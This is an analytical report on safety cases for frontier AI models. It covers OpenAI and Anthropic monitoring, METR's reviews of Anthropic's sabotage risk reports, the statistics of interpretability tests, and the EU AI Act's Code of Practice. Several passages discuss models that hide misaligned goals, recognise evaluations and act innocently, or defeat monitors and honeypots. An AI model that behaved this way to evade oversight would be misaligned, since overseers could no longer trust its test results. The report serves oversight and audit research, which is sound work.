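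*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first attempt at a real safety case, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages, organised around nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The usual plan for such a case is to argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that it is aligned, or that other controls would stop it. This plan proved inadequate for current models. Without monitoring, they could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so the case could not rely on the first argument. Interpretability would most directly support the second, but the evidence for alignment is still too weak to be sufficient on its own.

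### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that no frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

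OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, project management, and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in hardened test environments, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which a run may not proceed. IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

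Interpretability is not listed separately in that account or in the headings of Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The closest entries are monitoring and the measurement of alignment, and a developer could satisfy both with tests of behaviour and written reasoning.

OpenAI has nevertheless used activations for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that classifiers inspected the activations at every token the model produced and passed possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI required this system for all reinforcement learning with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that it increased the computation needed for the activity it covered by 20%.

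By late October the arrangement had apparently changed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) still lists activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring. But according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes because of their sensitivity and go straight to a language model that reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. The most likely explanation is that the probes flagged so much of this traffic that they no longer saved any work. If so, the monitoring evidence in OpenAI's safety cases for these runs has to come mainly from what the model writes and does.

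OpenAI's later statements suggest the same. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its account of safeguards from November, defines monitorability in terms of a model's reasoning and actions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises, in Greek, a further OpenAI proposal that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on monitorability, because OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models improve. A developer whose models write down less of their reasoning might then need evidence from the models' internals to meet the criteria, but the proposal as InfoCom describes it does not require any.

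Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the habit of listing risks. A list can include only the dangers someone has thought of, and Anthropic's list of sabotage concepts has the same limitation.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that the chance of a hidden flaw in a new model is 5%. A test detects 70% of flaws and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound models. If the model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls to

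(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7%.

Among 10,000 such models, 500 would be flawed and 9,500 sound. The test would pass 150 of the flawed models and 8,550 of the sound ones, so about 1.7% of the models that pass (150 out of 8,700) would be flawed.

A second, independent test of the same quality would pass 30% of those 150 flawed models and 90% of the 8,550 sound ones. That leaves 45 flawed models among 7,740, or about 0.6%. If the second test always agrees with the first, it passes the same 8,700 models, and the chance that a passing model is flawed stays at 1.7% however many times the developer runs it.

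As with layered misuse monitors, the second test helps this much only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, both on flawed models and on sound ones. Tests that use entirely different tools can still make correlated mistakes. If a model recognises both as tests and behaves innocently in both, examining its answers and examining its activations may each reveal nothing, because the model had no plan to misbehave during either test.

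The 5% is also an assumption, and a safety case should state it. If the starting chance were 20%, two clean and independent results would leave a 2.7% chance.

The figures also assume that the developer does not retrain a model after it fails. Suppose the developer retrains every model that fails the first test until it passes, and that in one flawed model in five the retraining hides the signal but leaves the flaw. Of the 350 flawed models that the test caught, 70 would then pass while still flawed. With the 150 that the test missed, 220 of the 10,000 models would be flawed, or 2.2%, and all 10,000 would have a clean result. The developer would also have lost its means of telling which ones are flawed, which is why Anthropic wanted to keep the features out of training.

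### Detection rates from planted flaws

Nobody can count the natural flaws that a test has missed, so a detection rate such as 70% usually comes from flaws that researchers planted. In the audit experiments, tools found the same quirk at very different rates depending on how researchers had planted it, which is one reason to be cautious about such figures. If a test that catches 70% of planted flaws catches only 20% of natural ones, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4.5%, and a second, independent clean result lowers it to 4.0%. A safety case that used the rate for planted flaws would put the chance after both results at 0.6%, about a seventh of the true figure.

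Small samples add to the problem. Anthropic's argument required three model organisms. Even if those three were a random sample of all possible flaws, catching every one would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 70% would take nine successes out of nine. The organisms are also not a random sample, because researchers choose flaws they can build and recognise.

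Repeating the contest with the red team does not necessarily help. Anthropic asked what to conclude if the red team wins a round and the developer then improves its procedures and wins the rest. The procedures may have improved in general, or only at catching the kinds of model that this red team produces. The contest can also make a useful test look poor, since a red team might insert a backdoor so narrow that ordinary training would never create it.

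Spot checks on real traffic don't require planted flaws. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its probes have cleared and sends it to the next layer for review. If reviewers found three real problems in that sample, the developer could estimate that the probes had passed about 60 in all. The estimate would only include misbehaviour that reviewers can recognise, so the method suits overt actions much better than concealed aims.

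### False confidence and evidence with different errors

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly. Part of the danger comes from how researchers score explanations. A routine that operates once in 10,000 sessions may be the one the safety case is about, but it hardly affects an average score. An explanation can therefore omit it and still score well by accounting for most of the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

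A convincing account of a mechanism can also make readers trust a test too much. Someone who believes that the test in the example catches 95% of flaws will think a clean result leaves a 0.3% chance of a flaw, when the true figure is 1.7%. They might then cancel the second test as unnecessary, even though it would have reduced the chance to 0.6%.

Internal and behavioural tests can fail together, as they did in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Mythos 5, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

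The example supports Neel Nanda's reply that imperfect evidence still helps if its errors differ from those of other tests. A white-box test that catches only 40% of flaws, both overall and among the 150 flawed models that passed the first test, would leave 90 of those models. With 10% false alarms as before, the chance that a model passing both tests is flawed would fall from 1.7% to about 1.2%. A behavioural test that catches 70% of all flaws would not lower the chance if it caught only 10% of those the first test missed, because it would pass 90% of the remaining flawed models and 90% of the remaining sound ones.

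A developer that wants credit for using two tests that make different errors should therefore measure how much those errors differ. It could run both tests on the same set of flawed models and publish how many each caught alone, how many both caught and how many both missed, since separate detection rates do not show this. It is somewhat encouraging that Anthropic's misuse probe complemented a text classifier better than a second text classifier did. However, misuse is easier to detect than concealed misalignment, and the joint figures would still come from planted flaws.

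Interpretability can also support a smaller premise, whose failure would do less damage to the case. Anthropic's second sketch concerns AI control, the attempt to limit what a model could do even if it were malign. It starts from

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned),

and tries to keep the last term low without assuming anything about the first. In one version, the developer observes the model in honeypots that it cannot tell from real work. To check that they are indistinguishable, researchers train a linear probe on the model's activations to separate the two. If the probe succeeds, the honeypots need more work. Anthropic notes that this standard may be too strict, because a probe can pick up accidental differences that the model would never use. A linear probe can also miss a difference that the model represents in a more complicated way, so failure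 to separate the two is evidence for the premise but does not prove it.

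## Outside evaluators and the access they need

A developer that writes its own safety case or risk report also decides what evidence goes into it. Outsiders cannot tell what the developer left out, and few could judge the interpretability results. Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that is also investigating Anthropic's security incidents, read and criticise several of its reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the pilot report that Bowman described, and METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts of that report.

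### What METR could see and what it doubted

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued, based on four general claims, that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agree |
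| The alignment assessment, which included interpretability work, found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its silent reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree, despite significant problems with the analysis |

METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also read a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions broadly reasonable and said the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

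The second claim, that a search for dangerous goals found nothing, offers little reassurance without the third, that the search would have found such goals if the model had them. METR doubted the third claim for two reasons. Much of the assessment used invented scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognising them affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there might be more.

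Its other main objection concerned the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small employee survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not do much on its own. The company made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and it had not used further training to test how well the model could learn to hide its reasoning.

Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and increased others. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage power-seeking, but the scan failed on 4% of the environments. METR became less concerned when it learned, among other things, that staff had looked over the environments missing from the scan. Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of covert sabotage, which had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. METR then worried slightly less about that test, but slightly more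 that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about overt misbehaviour, but weak evidence about a model that waits for a better opportunity. Developers also don't have this evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

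In May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

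METR could do little to check Anthropic's claims about the model's internals. As evidence for the March review, it lists documents, correspondence, published research and its own behavioural tests. It could judge whether Anthropic's interpretability results, if accurate, supported the conclusion, but nothing it lists would have let it repeat a suppression test or train its own probe on Opus 4.6.

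METR had even less to work with in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues from its alignment assessment that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR could not measure how serious that limitation was without data from the model. Mowshowitz summarises METR as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk is low.

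### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

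Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

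METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

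OpenAI's four outside assessors include Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that OpenAI has held talks to acquire. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule would not cover an evaluator that hopes to be bought, so the dependence rule matters more here.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to their models free of charge, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, nevertheless argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to be a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks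 an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, which partly address the criticism by letting METR publish without approval. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. A legal duty to admit auditors, which some American states are pursuing, would make access harder to withdraw. But even an evaluator with no authority can be useful. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

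### More access, less to publish

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration.

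METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had criticised the evidence in May with much weaker access, whereas in November it could say that the public account was too reassuring.

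Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In March the redactions had hardly mattered. Evaluators with deeper access see more of what a developer wants to keep secret, so the public has to rely more on the evaluators' word. The November work was separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, so it does not test the narrower redaction rule that now applies to METR's embedded team.

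Anthropic says it withholds information mainly because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In November it said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show others how to achieve it, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason deserves more scrutiny than the risk of misuse, because a developer also has a commercial interest in hiding facts that make it look reckless. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

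### What each kind of access allows

Evaluators need different access for different interpretability claims.

| Access | What an auditor could reproduce | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | No internal finding directly, but predictions that follow from one, such as which prompt edit stops a fault | Auditors may discover ways round the safeguards |
| Recorded activations | Presence: a probe's error rates on the auditor's own examples | Activations reveal the model's dimensions, and large quantities could help someone imitate it |
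| Steering | Influence: how behaviour changes when a pattern is suppressed | Steering could switch off refusals |
| Weights | Mechanism: circuit tracing, and tools that begin as copies of the model | A thief could run the whole model without safeguards |
| Training data and records | Whether a fault came from particular data, and whether training rewarded the model for hiding a feature | Exposure of valuable methods and of private or dangerous text |
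| Staff and internal documents | Which analyses the developer ran but did not report | Leaks, and time taken from other work |

These levels of access are not strictly ordered. In March, METR had read confidential documents but apparently could not inspect the model's activations. A university researcher with an open-weight model can run any interpretability tool on it but may know nothing about how the developer trained it.

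Some checks also need less access than they seem to. To repeat Anthropic's suppression test, an auditor could send the developer a pair of contrasting sentences and her own scenarios. The developer's computer would run the test and return only the answers, so the auditor would see neither weights nor activations. She should also submit control pairs that have no connection to testing, without saying which pairs are controls. This would be particularly useful because a control vector raised doubts about the test of Opus 4.8.

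An arrangement like this leaves the developer in charge of the computer, so the auditor would want evidence that the developer ran the model the public uses, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights taken at release and checked again during the audit. She also could not look for problems that nobody had anticipated. Supervised work on the developer's premises is better for that, because the auditor writes her own code. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and staff check only what leaves the building.

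METR's embedded team already works on Anthropic's equipment. If the company's risk assessors can run its interpretability tools, METR presumably can too. But the ban on architectural information could seriously hinder writing new tools, since even the length of a list of activations reveals something about the architecture. Anthropic could let METR see such details on its premises and redact them from publications, as it does with other secrets.

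Evaluators also have to show that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. A private interview could reveal that an awkward experiment was left out of a system card, which access to activations would not show.

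### How to check an interpretability finding

An auditor with access still has to decide what evidence would confirm an explanation of the model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no standard way of auditing its experiments, which discourages people from using them where safety matters. They list common mistakes and a check for each. Auditors should test the explanation on new and deliberately altered inputs, and on random samples rather than chosen examples. They should run the same method on a randomised model or with scrambled labels, where it ought to fail. To test a causal claim, they should also intervene on the model.

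Their main worked example is activation patching. Suppose a developer says that component k carries a model's recognition of a test. The auditor runs the model on a prompt that announces an evaluation, then copies k's activation into a run on a prompt x that announces a real user. She calculates

Δ(k) = F(patched model, x) − F(original model, x),

where F could be the log-odds that the model mentions a test. A large Δ(k) suggests that k contributes to the recognition. For a whole circuit C, she should also check that every part is needed. If d measures how far the circuit's behaviour differs from the model's, then for every k in C,

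d(M, C without k) > d(M, C).

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which components look important. Suppose that patching component A raises the log-odds from −6 to −3 on one prompt and has no effect on another, while patching component B has no effect on the first prompt and raises the log-odds from −1 to 1 on the second. Averaged over the two prompts, A has the larger effect on log-odds (1.5, against 1 for B), but B has the larger effect on probability (about 23 percentage points, against about 2 for A). A developer that tried both measures could publish only the one that supported its claims, so an auditor should ask for both or agree on one beforehand.

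She should also settle in advance how close a repeat has to be to the original result to confirm it. The highest rate of misbehaviour Anthropic found in the honeypot test of Sonnet 4.5 was about 8% of 100 scenarios. Even if the true rate is 8%, two runs on different sets of 100 can easily differ by seven percentage points by chance, so a repeat that gave 3% would neither confirm nor refute the original figure. She would learn much more by taking the one pattern that produced the highest rate and testing it on several hundred new scenarios than by repeating all 14 patterns on the old ones.

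Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, including tests of whether a component is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They cite recent calls for claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. This support is not fully independent, because three of the survey's authors, including Barez, also wrote the auditing proposal.

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. Researchers would post failed replications, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform, and experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, if someone showed that activation oracles often wrongly indicate that a model is aware of being tested, anyone relying on Anthropic's oracle readings of Opus 4.6 would know to recheck them. Peer review handles such corrections badly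 because it usually ends when a paper is published.

The proposal suits methods and open models better than frontier systems. Volunteers can show that a type of probe fails under some conditions, but they cannot rerun it on a model whose activations are secret. An embedded evaluator could rerun it and post the result, if the developer allowed it to publish enough detail. Lan and colleagues caution that a finding can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should trust their system until it has worked in practice.

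### Certification and insurance

*Interpretability as Alignment* goes further and claims that internal evidence could support a market for assurance. Permanent logs would link a model's decisions to the circuits behind them. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on each new version to see whether those circuits still worked the same way. Insurers would examine circuits that matter for safety and look for known patterns of deception, then price the risk.

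Very little of this is possible for a frontier model today. Researchers have not identified the circuits that such logs would refer to, and might not agree on them. The paper acknowledges that mechanistic work needs scarce experts and a lot of computation, that the field lacks standard benchmarks, and that the necessary tools and institutions do not exist at scale. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account creates unwarranted confidence. A certificate could make that problem worse, because its readers would see the conclusion without the doubts.

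Insurance has a further problem, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a policy pays $100 million, that a flawed model has a 10% chance of triggering it, and that a sound model never does. If 5% of models are flawed, the expected payout is

0.05 × 0.10 × $100 million = $500,000.

Suppose the model passes the internal test from the previous section. If the test caught natural flaws as often as planted ones, the chance of a flaw would fall to 1.7% and the expected payout to about $172,000. Because it catches natural flaws less often, the chance is actually 4.5% and the expected payout about $447,000. An insurer that used the detection rate for planted flaws would undercharge by roughly $275,000 per policy.

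Insurers normally correct such mistakes by watching claims come in. That works for car accidents, which are frequent and mostly unrelated, but catastrophic failures of AI models would be rare and could affect many customers at once. If 50 policyholders used the same flawed model, one fault could cost the insurer $5 billion.

Narrower products are more realistic. A certifier could test a misuse probe on new requests labelled by experts and publish the probe's rates of missed attacks and false alarms. An insurer could offer a discount to companies that ran the probe and check whether they filed fewer misuse claims than similar companies that did not. The certificate would need to name the model version and expire when the developer retrained the model, because a probe that worked on the old activations might fail on the new ones.

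## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

Certificates and insurance are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law. Someone refused a job or a loan wants to know what counted against them, and the Act has explicit rules on explaining decisions. A regulator worried about a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, needs to know whether it has dangerous tendencies that its tests would miss. The Act's rules for the most advanced of these models concern risk and largely leave the choice of methods to the developers. People sometimes cite the Act as a legal demand for interpretability, which confuses these two needs.

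### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 13 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must describe its accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

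Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

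Neither article requires an account of the network's computations. Part of the explanation concerns the organisation, such as whether a recruiter read the application or simply followed the score, and studying activations could not reveal that. To explain the model's part, a deployer can often change the input and run the system again. Suppose a language model scores applications out of 100, the employer rejects those below 50, and one applicant gets 42. If removing a two-year career gap raises the score to 58, while changing the degree raises it only to 43, the employer can explain that the gap mattered and the degree hardly did. Asking the model for its reasons would be easier, but the reasons it gives may not reflect its actual computation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the ways AI agents fail to be transparent.

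Interpretability could also help when the applicant suspects that the model used a characteristic she never stated, such as her age. A probe could show that the model's activations contain an estimate of her age. Scoring the application again with that pattern suppressed would test whether it influenced the result. But the study of biased clinical models described earlier found that steering made age bias harder to recover, so these methods might supplement edited inputs but not replace them. Few companies have yet had to show what they would provide. Amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

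### What the Code requires for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

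A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code but Meta has not.

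The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter, although several provisions bear on it.

| Subject | Duty on signatories | Treatment of model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluations | Use methods that are at least state of the art | Optional: the examples include red-teaming and model organisms, but no interpretability method |
| Validity of evaluations | Ensure that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Optional: one example is reasoning text that represents the model's "inner workings" |
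| Access for evaluators before release | Give internal and outside teams adequate access | Conditional duty: activations and gradients "as appropriate" |
| Access for outside evaluators after release | Provide the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any chains of thought | Absent: no mention of activations |
| Safety measures | Adopt appropriate measures that withstand attack | Optional: one example is making chain-of-thought reasoning more transparent |
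| Identifying risks | Consider a list of possible sources of risk | Duty to consider "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" |
| Incident reports | Analyse the root cause | Absent: no duty to examine activations |

The conditional duty to grant access matters most to outside auditors. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, and activations appear in a list introduced by that word. A signatory would therefore find it hard to justify refusing access to activations in every case. But it only has to grant access that is suitable and necessary for assessing the risk, and it may take security into account. An evaluator checking whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests would have a much stronger case for access to activations than one testing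 whether it gives dangerous biological advice, who might not need them.

The phrase "state of the art" could also make a method compulsory without the Code naming it. The glossary defines the phrase as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Since 2025, Anthropic has published tests that suppress evaluation awareness, so the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could argue that other signatories should do something comparable. A developer could reply that the tests are still too unreliable, citing the doubts about Anthropic's control vectors. It would still have to address the problem, because signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, by whatever method they choose.

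The Code is stricter than the rule in Anthropic's own policy under which Opus 4.8 did not need a new Risk Report. The Code lets a developer skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Equal capability alone does not qualify a model; there must also be no known difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk. A model could therefore lose its exemption if a suppression test revealed greater dishonesty.

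### Whether the Code should have named a method

When the European Commission (2024) published the first draft of the Code, it described a balance between clear requirements and the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves. By the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs had replaced performance indicators with stronger reporting commitments. The final text also encourages recognition for developers that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Because this approach judges developers by outcomes, it does not require methods that are too immature to guarantee good ones.

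The history of sparse autoencoders supports the drafters. If a code written in 2024 had required every developer to audit its models with them, companies would have had to keep using a method that Google DeepMind deprioritised a year later. A developer could have met the requirement by producing millions of labelled features without establishing whether the model was safe. In 2025 Amodei also opposed mandating interpretability, despite his hopes for it, because it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use it.

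The case for a mandate starts from the fact that judging by outcomes works only if someone can observe them. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust emissions without knowing how the engine works. With concealed misalignment, the relevant outcome is how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, which ordinary tests may never show. A developer that relies on those tests could report excellent results and appear to comply even if its model were misaligned.

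This objection justifies requiring developers to estimate how far a model's recognition of tests changed its results, but not requiring them to use a particular tool. The AI Office could ask every signatory to provide this estimate, describe its controls and state how uncertain the estimate is. Signatories could make the estimate using steering, more realistic tests or recorded user requests. The Code already comes close to this by requiring that results reflect behaviour outside the test, although it suggests only general ways of showing that they do, such as documenting how the test differs from real use.

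The chairs and vice-chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases and ongoing guidance from the AI Office. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. Guidance is a better place than the Code for technical detail because methods can change between reviews. Anthropic, for example, changed how it measured unspoken awareness several times in less than a year.

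### Four ways for a white-box finding to reach the AI Office

A developer's own safety report is the most direct way for the AI Office to see the results of a suppression test. Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must write a Model Report that justifies accepting the risks and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, which would cover a relevant suppression test if the developer had run one. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while the public may get only a summary. The Office could therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published reviews.

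Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a suppression test, these would show how the steered model answered, but not whether the developer had tried 14 patterns and emphasised one. The Office would need the full set of results, the controls and preferably the code.

The Code also lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of information that belongs in a Model Report, and OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra fit that description. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and has until 60 days after the incident is resolved to provide a root-cause analysis. This timetable suits incidents like Anthropic's, where the company revised its diagnosis 41 days after the first disclosure. The analysis must cover the factors that contributed to the model's outputs, and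 edited reruns can identify many of those factors.

Independent evaluators could also contribute white-box findings. Signatories must generally involve them before release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or the signatory searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The evaluators' available reports go into the Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies' practices with these provisions and gives activations as an example in its summary of adequate access. The Code's wording is more conditional, so an evaluator who wants activations would still have to explain why the risk in question warrants them.

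The remaining ways depend on the Office's own powers. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can request documents and any further information needed to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The Office could request a developer's unpublished suppression results, but this power seems less suited to making a developer run a new experiment.

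If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase seems broad enough to cover activations and steering, which source code alone would not cover because it does not contain the model's parameters. Under its own regulation, the Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, so officials would have to know in advance which internals they needed. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

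Of these routes, only an Article 92 evaluation would let the Commission look inside a model without relying on someone else having chosen to do so. The Commission would need staff who could train a probe and recognise a bad control. In 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay much more for technical experts.

### What the Office has done with its powers

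Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but that Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began.

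The powers took effect on 2 August, and the Office used Article 91 within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation.

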